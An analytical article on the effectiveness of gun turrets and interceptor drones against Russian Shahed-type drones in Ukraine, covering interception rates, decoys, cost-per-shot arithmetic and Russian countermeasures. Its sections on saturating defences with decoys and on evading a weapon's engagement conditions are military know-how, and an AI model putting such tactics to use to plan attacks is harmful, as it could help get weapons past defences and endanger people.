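Later reports gave larger counts but still omitted the number of attempts. At the end of October the Defence Ministry reported that turrets had destroyed dozens of drones over Kyiv in a month, and that the private air-defence project's count had passed 60 targets, according to OBOZ.UA's *Знищили десятки ворожих дронів*. In November the company that operates Kyiv's turrets told BBC News Ukraine that it had 17 in the city, up from the 12 President Zelenskyy had announced in early October. The BBC also reported that turrets in the capital region had shot down dozens of targets, including cruise missiles.

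### Twenty-eight per cent

Yurii Cherevashenko, the deputy commander of the Air Force, told a parliamentary commission of inquiry on 6 October that Ukraine had about 200 turrets and that their effectiveness ranged from 20% to 40%, averaging 28%, according to Focus' *12 турелей против дронов РФ*. He said the result depended on the area and on how many drones Russia sent, according to Novyny.LIVE's *У Києві встановили понад 12 турелей для боротьби з дронами РФ*. Turrets had hit some targets as far away as 1,400 metres, but they usually destroyed jet drones within 800 metres.

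This is better evidence than any of the counts. Cherevashenko had no obvious reason to make the turrets look bad, a member of parliament streamed the hearing on YouTube, and the commission could ask the Air Force for the underlying records.

The 28% success rate could be a share of the drones the turrets fired at or of all the drones they detected. Cherevashenko pointed out that a turret detects a target much further away than it can shoot. If he was counting every detected drone, his failures include drones that never came within range, and the success rate when the turrets fired would be higher than 28%.

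The turrets are the last line of defence, so they mostly face drones that aircraft, interceptor drones and jamming have failed to stop. Those drones may be faster or lower than average, or arrive in worse weather. A gun at the target gets a head-on shot, but crews often place turrets on the approaches to a site instead. UNIAN's *Боротьба з реактивними БПЛА* also reports that Ihnat said the chance of a kill drops considerably once a drone has begun its dive.

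A turret that stops 28% of drones can still be worth having. Bohdan Dolintse, a military analyst cited by Focus, suggested two to four turrets for each important site. At that rate, if the turrets fail independently, two would stop 48% of drones and four would stop 73%. Reaching 90% would take about seven. The failures won't be fully independent, though, because fog shortens the range of every gun at once. If several drones arrive together, the turrets also have to divide their fire.

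At $150,000 each, a group of four would cost $600,000. That is far less than the roughly $4 million DroneXL gives for a single Patriot missile, although nobody would normally fire a Patriot at a Shahed.

Cherevashenko also told the commission that an operator orders every shot, mainly to protect other units nearby. His testimony supports the BBC's account of who approves the shot over Babel's. If Cherevashenko is right, the 28% describes semi-autonomous weapons, and there is no public success rate for Ukrainian turrets that select their own targets.

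### National interception rates

Ukraine's overall record against drones is much better than 28%, but it covers all the country's defences. The data analyst Marcus Welsch compiles monthly rates from Air Force reports. His *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII* gives 84% for November 2025 and 81% for December. The rate reached 91.5% in May 2026, which Welsch attributes to better coordination and more interceptor drones in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*. It fell again in July, mainly because Russia was sending more jets, according to *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (2026).

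The General Staff's October count, reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), includes only Shahed-type attack drones. For November, the latest full month, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 5,284 drones downed out of 6,421. It also lists more missiles shot down than launched, so its totals need some caution.

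| Month | Drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 84% | Welsch |
| December 2025 | 81% | Welsch |
| April 2026 | 89% | Welsch |
| May 2026 | 91.5% | Welsch |
| June 2026 | 90.1% | Welsch |
| July 2026 | 86.8% | Welsch |
| October 2026 (Shahed types only) | 75% | UA.News |
| November 2026 | 82% | Owl Insight |

None of these figures measures automatic weapons. The General Staff's report for 22–28 November, in Interfax-Ukraine's *П'ять із шести російських ударних дронів не долетіли до цілей в Україні*, lists aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles, electronic warfare, mobile gun teams and drone units, but doesn't list turrets separately. It counts drones that the defenders "suppressed" as well as those they shot down, so jamming a drone off course adds to the rate. Destroying a decoy also adds to it, and decoys made up 38% of the drones in December 2025.

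Interception rates also change when Russia changes its mix of drones. In that November week, Ukraine stopped 77% of the jets and 91% of the other drones, for an overall rate of 83%. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jets and about 70 other drones got through. Jets made up nearly 60% of the attack. If they had made up 20% and Ukraine had stopped the same share of each type, the overall rate would have been 88%.

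Ukraine stopped 66% of jet drones in October and 77% in that week. The turrets became famous at about this time, but they may not explain the improvement. Asked on television on 7 October whether turrets were the reason for an earlier rise, Ihnat replied "not because of this" and said that their share of the kills was still fairly low. He roughly estimated it at up to 10%, against 20% for interceptor drones and 30–40% for aircraft, according to OBOZ.UA's *Не только турели*. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* also reports that fighter aircraft play the key role against jet drones.

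A weapon's share of the kills is a poor guide to its success rate. A turret could hit every drone that came within a kilometre and still account for few kills nationally, because most drones never pass that close to one. A weapon that usually misses can account for a large share if the army uses it often enough.

In February 2026 Cherevashenko, who then commanded Ukraine's unmanned air-defence systems, said that interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the drones destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). President Zelenskyy put their average success rate at 68%, according to UNITED24 Media. The first figure is the interceptors' share of all drones destroyed and the second is how often they succeed, so both can be true. Neither measures automation, because human crews fly many of the interceptors, and Cherevashenko described finding people for those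 crews as the biggest challenge.

The 68% rate for interceptors and the 28% rate for turrets are not directly comparable. Zelenskyy's figure for interceptors dates from when most targets had propellers, while the turrets' figure comes from an autumn with many more jets. An interceptor crew can also chase a drone for several minutes, whereas a turret can engage it only for the seconds it is within range.

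### USS Gravely

The best-known recent use of Phalanx was against a missile. On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. US Central Command announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot it down without damage or injuries, but did not name the weapon used. US officials then told CNN that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship and that Phalanx had destroyed it.

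A subsonic cruise missile covers a mile in five or six seconds, so this was the kind of emergency the navy bought the gun for. The public accounts don't make clear whether Phalanx was in its automatic mode or an operator fired it. The ship's combat-system recordings would show which, but they are not public.

We can infer almost nothing about Phalanx's success rate from one success in one attempt. The same calculation that gave a range of 54% to 100% for six out of six gives 2.5% to 100% here. The case does show that Phalanx can stop a real missile at the last moment, which is useful evidence because navies have rarely had to use it this way.

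### Missing data

The most important information missing from the public record is about failed engagements. The Air Force must hold some record of them, since Cherevashenko could not otherwise have calculated an average. Publishing the drone type, weather and outcome for even 200 engagements would let readers estimate a 28% success rate to within about 6 percentage points and see whether the turrets do much worse against jets than against propeller-driven drones. Ukraine has reason to keep these details secret, because Russia could use them to pick the best conditions for an attack.

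Data on shots at false targets are scarcer still. None of the Ukrainian claims includes the number of times a turret fired at a bird, a friendly drone or a patch of cloud, or the number of times an operator refused a shot the software had proposed. Without those numbers, readers can't tell from a success rate whether a turret is selective, because one that fired at everything would destroy just as many Shaheds as long as it had ammunition and time left.

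No one has published an independent test against an opponent who adapts, either. The Sumy exercises involved no enemy trying to beat the turret. In combat there is one, but Cherevashenko gave his 28% figure on 6 October, a day after the president announced Kyiv's turrets, so Russian planners had little time to study the guns there. They had longer around Kharkiv, where private crews were using Sky Sentinel by the spring. Comparing monthly success rates in the two regions would show whether the turrets become less effective as the enemy learns about them, but the Air Force has published only the national average.

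## Can decoys and sheer numbers exhaust the defence?

When Israel attacked the Syrian anti-aircraft missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on 9 June 1982, it first sent in drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired, which used up the missiles they had ready and showed Israel where each radar was. Israeli aircraft and radar-homing missiles then struck while the crews were reloading. By the usual account, Israel destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day and lost no aircraft to them.

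Those batteries had human crews, but the same trick works on an automatic weapon, and in one respect it works better. A crew fooled by a decoy one night may hesitate the next, but a weapon with a fixed engagement rule will keep firing at the same kind of decoy until someone changes the rule. Anyone who can build an object that satisfies the rule can therefore choose when the weapon fires and what it fires at.

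How much the attacker gains depends on what the defender runs short of, which could be money, ammunition or time. Cheap guns and interceptor drones have eased the shortage of money considerably, but have done much less to ease the shortage of time.

### Plywood, foam and a radar reflector

Russia's two main decoys are Gerbera and Parodiya. Gerbera looks like a Geran-2 but is made of cheap materials (Black, *Russian Drone Warfare*, 2025). Ukrainian military intelligence found plywood, foam and foreign electronics in it, and says that Russia assembles it in Yelabuga (Perepechko, *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts*). The agency said in November 2024 that Russia was using Gerberas to overload Ukraine's air defences, and it traced components to the United States, China, the Netherlands and Switzerland (Hodunova, 2024).

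Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and that of a Shahed-136 at $50,000 to $70,000. Black cites a lower estimate of $35,000 for a Geran-2 built in Russia, down from the $200,000 that Russia reportedly paid for each imported one. By these estimates, a decoy costs roughly between a twelfth and a thirty-fifth as much as the drone it imitates.

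Parodiya is cruder. Its airframe is largely plywood and its electronics cost no more than $200, according to an analysis by Defense Express that the Kyiv Post relays. It imitates a Shahed on radar with a Luneburg lens, UNITED24 Media reports. The lens is a ball of material that focuses incoming radio waves onto a metal surface on its far side, which reflects them back the way they came. A small plywood aircraft that would normally return a weak echo therefore returns a strong one. Decoys also copy the flight profile of strike drones, according to a later UNITED24 Media article. Echo strength, speed and course are most of what a radar can measure at long range, so a weapon that relies on those alone has little basis for distinguishing a Parodiya from a Shahed.

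Decoys can still be dangerous, so a defender who recognises one cannot safely ignore it. Ukrainian intelligence says a Gerbera can carry a warhead. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, writes that some decoys have small shaped charges and that decoys also film what they fly over. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new decoy drone is all Chinese parts* describes a newer decoy that carries a bomb. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Operation False Target*, uncovered a Russian plan to mix a deadlier weapon in among the decoys.

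### How many drones, and how many of them fake

Russia launched about 13,300 long-range drones in 2024, according to Air War Monitor figures quoted by Unmanned Airspace, and 54,538 in 2025, by Anokhin's count. Most of that growth came early in 2025. The monthly total doubled from 2,629 in January to 5,438 in June. *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a plateau of roughly 5,000 a month after that. The total jumped again in spring 2026, peaking at about 8,150 in May. The Ukrainian data journalists at Texty.org.ua counted at least 57,549 launches from January to October 2026, already more than in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*.

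The share of decoys is harder to establish. In September 2025 Ukrainian officials began publishing an approximate number of strike drones for each attack, and analysts treat the remainder as decoys. Anokhin uses those figures for the autumn. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* gives a split for February 2026, and his *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XV* gives one for March (it calls the strike drones "Shahed or Gerbera", where "Gerbera" is evidently a slip for "Geran"). The April figure comes from a summary of the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*.

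| Month | Drones launched | Decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,643 | 42% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 42% | Anokhin |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 38% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 37% | Welsch |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | 37% | Welsch |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34% | Institute for Science and International Security |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | unknown, probably low | Owl Insight |

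Welsch's figure for December 2025 was 38%, two percentage points below Anokhin's. This difference means little because the official numbers of strike drones are only approximate.

Anokhin's table also implies that decoys made up 41% of launches over the whole of 2025, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because he had no official split for January to August. He estimated that 59% of launches in each of those months were strike drones, so the annual average extends the autumn ratio to the earlier months.

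The share of decoys also varies a lot from night to night. On 5–6 December 2025 Russia launched 653 drones, of which about 300 were strike drones, so 54% were decoys. In smaller attacks on particular targets, the share can be as low as 20%. UNITED24 Media quotes the Air Force spokesman as saying that decoys make up "up to 50%" of a swarm, which fits the larger attacks but would be misleading as an average.

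Nobody outside the Ukrainian military seems to know what share of Russia's drones were decoys in late 2026. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* shows that the General Staff's report for 22–28 November groups Gerberas and Parodiyas with ordinary Shaheds. The pseudonymous newsletter Owl Insight describes the number of decoys that month as "highly likely a low number" but gives no evidence.

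Some arithmetic supports it, at least for that week. Russia launched about 1,911 drones, of which 1,126 were jets. If 37% had still been decoys, as in March, only about 80 would have been propeller-driven Shaheds, which seems too few. Russia also has a good reason to send fewer decoys now, because a plywood aircraft with a piston engine can't pass for a Geran-4 on any sensor that measures speed. However, Frontliner reported in July that decoys still made up 35–40% of large attacks and that Russia planned to build about 50,000 of them in 2026, alongside 60,000 strike drones. A fall since the summer seems likely, and one good week of official data would be enough to confirm or refute it.

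Totals also differ between sources. For October 2026, the General Staff counted 6,473 drones (UA.News), OBOZ.UA counted 6,076, and Owl Insight's figures imply 5,984. For November, OBOZ.UA gives 5,990 and Owl Insight 6,421, so they disagree on whether the attacks grew. Classification may explain part of this, since OBOZ.UA notes that the Air Force has listed the Geran-5 sometimes as a drone and sometimes as a missile. The General Staff describes all the drones it counted as Shahed-type strike drones, yet its total is higher than the other two, which include decoys. Either its label covers decoys or it counts attacks that the others leave out. The differences are about 8%, which is small compared with the changes between seasons.

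### When a shot is worth its price

Suppose an object has a chance *p* of being a real attack drone. A shot costs *c* and destroys the object with probability *k*, and a real drone that gets through does damage *D*. Firing prevents damage worth *pkD* on average, so it pays if

*pkD* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*kD*).

With a $3,000 shot, a 70% kill chance and $1 million at stake, the threshold is 3,000 / 700,000, or 0.43%. The defender should fire even at an object that is 99.5% likely to be plywood. (The earlier threshold for false alarms was much higher because it allowed for the harm of hitting an airliner. Here the only loss is the shot.)

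At every decoy share reported from Ukraine, such a shot is still well worth its cost. If 40% of the drones are decoys, *p* is 60%, and the defender can justify spending up to $420,000 a shot. A machine-gun burst is cheaper still. Sky Sentinel fires about 26 rounds in two seconds, which would cost roughly $100 at $4 a round.

With $1 million at stake, firing a $4 million Patriot missile would not be worth the cost even if the drone were certainly real.

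At a 70% kill chance, destroying one drone or decoy takes 1.43 shots on average, or about $4,300. A Gerbera decoy costs $2,500, so the attacker has a slight cost advantage on each one. But the decoys fly with real attack drones. In a mix of 60% Geran-2s at $35,000 each and 40% Gerberas, the average target costs Russia $22,000, about five times what the defender pays to destroy it. A defender who used one Patriot missile per target would pay about 180 times what Russia does.

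Ukraine has moved quickly towards the cheap end of this range. By Texty.org.ua's count, interceptor drones flew almost 55% more combat sorties in March 2026 than in February, and destroyed more than 3,500 drones in May. At $4,300 each, those kills would have cost about $15 million, slightly less than four Patriot missiles.

However, purchase price is the wrong measure for a weapon that the defender can't replace. Frontliner reports that Lockheed Martin makes up to 52 PAC-3 missiles a month, which Patriot uses against ballistic missiles, while Russia fires more than 100 ballistic missiles a month at Ukraine. Suppose a PAC-3 has a 70% chance of stopping a ballistic missile next week that would do $20 million of damage. Keeping it is then worth $14 million, whatever it cost to buy. Decoys can still do great harm if crews fire even a few of their scarce missiles at them, and cheap weapons help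 partly by giving the crews something else to fire.

Shots that are cheap to buy have a shorter range, so the defender needs many more launch points and people to run them. The shots also take time.

### Ten arrivals and sixteen seconds

A gun with an effective range of 800 metres has about 16 seconds to engage propeller-driven Shaheds flying straight at it. If it needs 5 seconds to aim at, hit and check each target, it can engage three. Suppose ten objects arrive together, four of them are decoys, and the gun can't tell which. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every engagement succeeds.

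Six of the ten objects are real, so on average 1.8 of the three that the gun destroys are real, and 4.2 real drones get through. If the gun could sort them perfectly, it would spend all three engagements on real drones and only 3 would get through. In general, if *r* of *n* objects are real and the gun can engage *m* of them, the average number of real drones that get through is

*r*(1 − *m*/*n*).

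Without the decoys, three of the six real drones would have got through. The four decoys therefore got an extra 1.2 drones through. At $2,500 a decoy, that is about $8,300 for each extra drone. Sending one more Geran-2 against a gun that is already busy also gets one more drone through, but costs at least $35,000. So decoys remain good value even when each shot costs the defender almost nothing, because they take up the gun's time.

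Each additional decoy helps the attacker less. Twelve decoys would let five of the six real drones through on average, and thirty would let 5.5 through. Decoys can get at most three more real drones through, because the gun would stop only three without them.

The defender can buy more guns. Four could engage all ten objects if no two fired at the same one, but two would be enough if the defender could identify the decoys perfectly. The two extra turrets cost $300,000, while the decoys cost $10,000. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because turrets last for many attacks and decoys for only one. But the attacker also chooses where to strike. Ukraine's roughly 200 turrets would provide four each for 50 sites, and Russia needs to overload only one site at a time.

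Sorting looks like the better investment, then, even if it's imperfect. Suppose a camera labels 80% of the real drones and 80% of the decoys correctly, and the gun engages the objects labelled real first. About 3.4 real drones get through, so this sorting achieves most of the possible reduction from 4.2 to 3. Ranking the objects is better than ignoring those labelled decoys, because the gun can still shoot at them if it has seconds left over.

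The lens on a Parodiya does not disguise its shape or heat, so a camera or an infrared sensor has a real chance of identifying it as a decoy. A Gerbera should be harder to identify because it copies the Geran's outline. Frontliner says flatly that Ukrainian air defences cannot distinguish attack drones from decoys. That may be true of radar at long range, but officials have published a breakdown of the two, which suggests that somebody can tell them apart, if only afterwards from the wreckage.

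Sorting also has to happen early. If the camera needs one second per object and starts only when the drones come within range, sorting ten objects takes 10 of the 16 seconds and leaves time for only one engagement. Firing at random would work better. A defender who wants sorting therefore has to pay for sensors further out and a link that sends their results to the gun.

The value of sorting also depends on how well the gun shoots. In this example, perfect sorting saves 1.2 drones if the gun never misses, but only about a third of a drone if each engagement succeeds 28% of the time, the average the Air Force reported for its turrets. Better aim would probably help the present turrets more than better sorting.

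Armed decoys further weaken the case for sorting. Suppose a Gerbera with a warhead would do $100,000 of damage. With the same $3,000 shot and 70% kill chance, it pays to fire at every recognised Gerbera if more than 4.3% of them carry warheads. For a $100 burst with the same kill chance, the threshold is 0.14%. Russia therefore needs to arm only a few of its decoys to make all of them worth shooting at, if the defender has time.

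At its highest rate of fire, Phalanx has enough rounds for about ten two-second bursts before its crew has to reload. Against a long stream of slow decoys, that limit could matter more than the time available to shoot at each one.

### Do bigger attacks get more drones through?

Ukraine's interception rate mostly doesn't fall on the nights with the most drones, as it should if numbers alone exhausted its defences. On the four nights in February 2026 when Russia sent around 400 drones, Ukraine stopped at least 89%, against 87% for the whole month, according to Welsch. On 23–24 March Russia launched 982 drones and missiles within 24 hours, a record at the time. Welsch found that the interception rate did not decline in that month's two largest waves, and was significantly higher in their daytime parts than at night.

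Anokhin's figures for 2025 support this. In attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day, as many as 40–50% hit something, while in some of the largest attacks only about 5% did. On 26–27 December, for example, Russia launched 519 drones and achieved 25 hits.

Decoys partly explain the lower hit rate of large attacks. Large attacks contain more of them, and a Gerbera decoy that hits nothing lowers the rate even if it helped a Geran strike drone get through. Excluding decoys narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On 5–6 December, about 300 strike drones made 60 hits, or 20%, compared with an average of 29% for the month. Distance also matters. Anokhin names short flights to cities near the border or the front as a main reason for successful strikes, while large attacks tend to go deep into the country, where more defenders can fire at the drones.

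These numbers are evidence that Russia can't swamp the whole of Ukraine's air defence with plywood decoys, but we can infer little from them about a single gun. Over 24 hours, 982 drones and missiles is an average of about 41 an hour across a large country. A turret is at risk of being overwhelmed only if several reach it within the same few seconds, and nobody publishes figures on how often that happens.

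Anokhin also argues that the big drone waves serve mainly to wear down the defences so that much more expensive missiles get through, and only secondarily to hit targets. Welsch's monthly figures don't show this. Ukraine stopped 89% of cruise missiles in March, when Russia launched record drone waves, and 68% in July, when there were fewer drones (Welsch). But Russia fired 98 cruise missiles in March and 253 in July, so the number of missiles may have mattered far more than the number of drones. A monthly average also can't show whether drones opened a gap on a particular night.

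Large numbers of drones can exhaust a defence with depth, but doing so is expensive. *Russian air defenses are working better*, a Euromaidan Press summary of a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, describes Ukraine's use of this tactic against Russia. To hit a well-protected target, Ukraine has often had to send more than 100 drones along one line to exhaust that sector's defences before firing cruise missiles or larger drones. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, a first wave of 100 costs $2 million to $8 million. In a typical attack on a protected target, about 10 of 100 to 150 drones arrive, and they often do negligible damage. Ukraine has sometimes found ways to game the Russian defences, but the institute's analysts say these techniques rarely work twice.

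Defence in depth uses several layers, each of which reduces the number of drones that reach the next. Black describes Ukraine's layers as electronic jamming, machine guns for low-flying drones, and interceptor drones for those beyond the guns' reach. Ukrainian officials have given average success rates of 68% for interceptor drones and 28% for turrets. At those rates, if 100 drones meet the interceptors first, 32 reach the turrets and about 23 get through. A gun that would otherwise have faced ten drones might face three, which it has time to engage.

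But layers can saturate too. Suppose the interceptor crews can take on only 50 of the 100 drones. They destroy 34, the other 66 reach the guns, and about 48 get through, twice as many as before. This optimistically assumes that the guns still have time to engage every drone that reaches them.

An attacker can also make a layer ineffective by sending drones it seldom stops. Frontliner overstated the case in July 2026 when it wrote that interceptor drones could not shoot down jets flying at up to 500 km/h. Anokhin had already noted reports of successful interceptions by the Ukrainian Sting drone, and newer interceptors are faster. But if interceptors seldom stop jets, nearly all of the jets are left to the guns, which have about 6 seconds for each Geran-4 instead of 16.

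Defenders have to buy, crew, supply and protect every layer of a layered defence. Russia concentrates attacks on individual points and often endangers the air-defence positions themselves, Welsch reports, and protecting those positions leaves other places short of defences. Black doubts that even NATO countries could afford to answer large attacks of this kind for long.

An attacker can make all this worse by stockpiling drones. Ukrainian military intelligence thought Russia could produce around 11,000 drones in August 2026, including decoys, and said Russia was holding back about 6,200 Gerans for the autumn and winter. Welsch doubts that there were large stockpiles before the middle of the year, based on the serial numbers of downed drones. If the stock exists, Russia can choose which night to use it, so the defender has to keep enough crews and ammunition ready every night.

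### What firing gives away

Gerberas can also show the attacker where the defences are, as the Israeli drones did in the Bekaa Valley. According to Ukrainian intelligence, they can carry equipment that detects air-defence positions from their radio emissions, and they can record where other drones strike. A decoy that draws fire over Kyiv may therefore be useful to Russia even if it costs the defender only $100 in bullets, since the next drones can fly around the gun or straight at it. In early April 2026 Russia attacked mobile air-defence units near Poltava with Geran-2s that operators steered through a live camera (Welsch). Nobody has said publicly how Russia found those units, so decoys may not have been involved.

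A defender can respond by holding fire until a Shahed is 500 metres away, which gives an observer less to see and the gun a better view of its target. That leaves less than 10 seconds, enough for one full engagement and most of another, whereas firing at 800 metres allowed three. Against a Geran-4, the gun would have 3.6 seconds, too little for even one engagement under the same assumptions.

Moving the guns between attacks avoids this loss of time, but a turret on a bridge needs a prepared site, a radar feed and a safe direction to fire in, so there may be few other places to put it. Crews could also let some drones pass at random so that a decoy reveals less, but some of those drones will be real.

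The easiest way for the defence to stay hidden would be to ignore recognised decoys. This would work only while Russia left them unarmed, and once Russian planners noticed that nobody was shooting at Gerberas, they would have good reason to put warheads in more of them.

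## Can an attacker stay outside the class of threats the weapon recognises?

An attacker can evade the weapon by making a real threat fail just one of the conditions for firing. In one respect this is easier than using a decoy, which has to meet every condition. Rules with many conditions miss some real drones even when nobody is trying to evade them. If a rule has five conditions and each accepts 98% of real drones, the weapon will accept only about 90% of them, assuming the errors are independent.

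An attacker can avoid meeting some of a weapon's conditions much more easily than others. A drone has to approach its target to hit it, so it must eventually meet Phalanx's conditions of decreasing range and a threatening course. But it doesn't have to fly at 180 km/h, exchange radio signals with an operator or have the triangular outline of a Shahed, and Russia has changed all three.

### Eleven countermeasures

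The standard survey of ways to protect drones from drone defences is *Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, 2024), written for the US National Defense University's journal. It lists eleven, which the table groups by the step of the defence each one attacks. Manoeuvre appears three times because it can work against several steps.

| Step attacked | Countermeasures | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
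| Sensing | Stealth; manoeuvre around defended areas | Stealthy shapes cost more, and planning a route takes good intelligence about the defences |
| Classification | Decoys; manoeuvre that imitates friendly traffic | Imitation takes detailed knowledge of the defender's procedures, and a look at the drone may expose it |
| Timing | Massing; manoeuvre from several directions at once | The attacker must accept heavy losses |
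| Reach (whether a shot or a jamming signal has any effect) | Hardened materials; better communications; better navigation; more onboard autonomy; cybersecurity | Added weight, price and complexity |
| All of these, by destroying the defence | Weapons on the drone itself; supporting artillery, missiles or troops | Someone has to find the defence first |

Five of the eleven come under reach, mainly because most drone defences in 2024 were jammers. A better radio link does not protect a drone from bullets. The article also surveys possibilities and gives few success rates. One that it does give is from a 2012 Naval Postgraduate School study, in which four of eight attacking drones typically hit a simulated destroyer.

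Kallenborn and Plichta's main warning is that protecting a drone involves trade-offs. More autonomy makes a drone less dependent on a signal that the enemy can jam, but gives the enemy more software to deceive. Anything added to the airframe also reduces payload and range. If protection makes a cheap drone expensive, the attacker loses much of the reason for using drones.

### Higher, then faster

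Ukraine's mobile gun crews learned to shoot down low-flying Shaheds after Russia began using them in 2022. During 2025 Russia flew many of them at 2 km or higher, above the reach of a heavy machine gun. Their shape and speed were unchanged, and range was the only condition for engagement they didn't meet. They still had to descend to hit anything, so a gun beside the target had one late chance to shoot them down.

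Ukraine's main response was the interceptor drone. A typical model, the Sting, costs around $2,300, and interception rates for ordinary Shahed-type drones peaked at about 95% in May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Welsch's figure for the month is lower, at 91.5%, perhaps because it covers all types of drone.

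Russia first used the jet-powered Geran-3 on a large scale in late July 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026). The Air Force spokesman said then that the way it flew made it look like a cruise missile on radar. Ukraine recorded only 180 launches of jet-powered drones in all of 2025. Russia then launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*.

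The journalists who reported the June and July figures say that Ukraine's leaders had not anticipated the jets. That explanation seems too generous, since the Geran-3 had been flying over Ukraine for almost a year. In July, Ukraine lacked a large stock of interceptors fast enough to use against it.

Some geometry shows why speed matters so much to an interceptor. The JetKiller, at its claimed 370 km/h, gains 190 km/h on a propeller-driven Shahed, so it can make up a 5 km gap in about a minute and a half. It can never catch a Geran-4 flying at 500 km/h from behind. If an interceptor has speed *u* and the drone flies straight at a greater speed *v*, an interception is possible only if the interceptor starts ahead of the drone, within an angle *θ* of its course, where

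sin *θ* = *u* / *v*.

For these two speeds, *θ* is about 48 degrees. A crew that could once chase drones in any direction now has to be roughly in front of them and needs earlier warning to launch the interceptor. Height makes this worse. Altman (2026) reported in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* that by late September 2026 the Geran-4 was using altitude as well as speed to evade cheap interceptors.

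By the autumn, Ukraine's interception rate had partly recovered. Ukraine shot down nearly 60% of Geran-4s over three months and up to 80% in some attacks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. New interceptors still in testing had shot down dozens of jet-powered drones, and gun turrets had hit some too. The General Staff gave no rate for the Geran-5, which flies higher and faster.

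Russia reached 1,500 jets about two months after the interceptors' best month, and Ukraine took about four more months to raise its interception rate for jets to 77%. Russia adapted faster partly because it already had the Geran-3 and mainly had to build more of them. The earlier cycle, from high-flying Shaheds to large numbers of interceptors, took about a year.

Jet-powered drones are useful to Russia even when Ukraine shoots them down. A drone that flies too fast for cheap interceptors becomes a target for fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles, and Ukraine is short of the missiles. However, the extra speed comes with a shorter range. Defence Blog gives the Geran-3 a range of up to 1,000 km, but gives two different figures for the Geran-4, 450 km and 850 km.

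### Fibre and stored maps against jamming

The second cycle began with jamming. Small attack drones near the front line originally depended on a radio link, and both armies learned to jam it. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin glass fibre, which carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Because these drones don't use a radio link, jammers can't disrupt them and radio receivers can't detect them. However, they have to carry a heavy reel, and the fibre can snag or snap.

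Ukraine's responses include a camera-guided turret, which took about two years to arrive. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in 2026 that it could destroy even fibre-optic drones, ITnews reports. The turret finds and tracks the drone and calculates its path, and an operator presses a button to fire. The K-2 brigade used it first, and more than ten units now have it. Fedorov gave no success rate, but the reasoning is sound, because the fibre hides a drone from radio equipment but not from a camera.

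Long-range drones depend on satellite navigation, which Ukraine also jams. In July 2024, Kallenborn and Plichta pointed out that a drone could instead navigate by comparing its camera view with stored satellite pictures. On 28 September 2026, *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) relayed a monitoring channel's claim, unconfirmed by officials, that a new Geran-5 could do this. Two weeks later, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported a similar warning from a Ukrainian defence adviser. By December, Russia was studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, according to *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026).

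Ukraine may also be able to use evasion against a narrow system, the camera navigation on Russian drones. Stanovych reports that an adviser to Ukraine's president warned in October that mass night attacks by such drones might force the country to consider turning off road and highway lights. If the ground no longer resembles the stored picture, the drone's software may fail to match them.

### Drones that dodge

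The evidence for Russian drones that dodge interceptors is thinner. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the defence minister, wrote that Shaheds had begun to manoeuvre as interceptors approached. He thought a camera found on one of them might be responsible, UNIAN reports. OBOZ.UA, writing in late April 2026 or soon after, adds that operators steer these Shaheds live. The operators may therefore have seen the interceptors coming and dodged them without any automatic system.

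Other changes target the interceptor's camera or the people who plan the defence:

- In winter 2025–26 a Geran appeared with an infrared light on its tail, apparently to dazzle interceptors, which usually attack from behind. Forsal's *Ukraiński wywiad ujawnia. Te drony oślepiają* notes that Ukraine had shown a similar light on one of its own bombers in December, so Russia may have copied it within weeks.
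- Russia has fitted Shaheds with dummy air-to-air missiles. Beskrestnov thinks the aim is to frighten off aircraft and make the drone look like a more important target.
- By September 2026 some Russian drones were firing nets at interceptors, according to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones*, which had reported Russian experiments with protecting reconnaissance drones since 2024.

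Nobody has published figures on how often any of these works. Comparing the results of interceptor attempts against drones with and without the tail light would show whether it helps, and Ukrainian crews already record video of most attempts. Until then, the safest conclusion is that Russia considers interceptors enough of a problem to spend money on protection from them.

### Patterns that fool a classifier

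The Russian changes mostly affected how a drone flies or communicates. If a weapon uses a trained image classifier, an attacker could also try an adversarial example, an input designed to make the classifier give the wrong answer.

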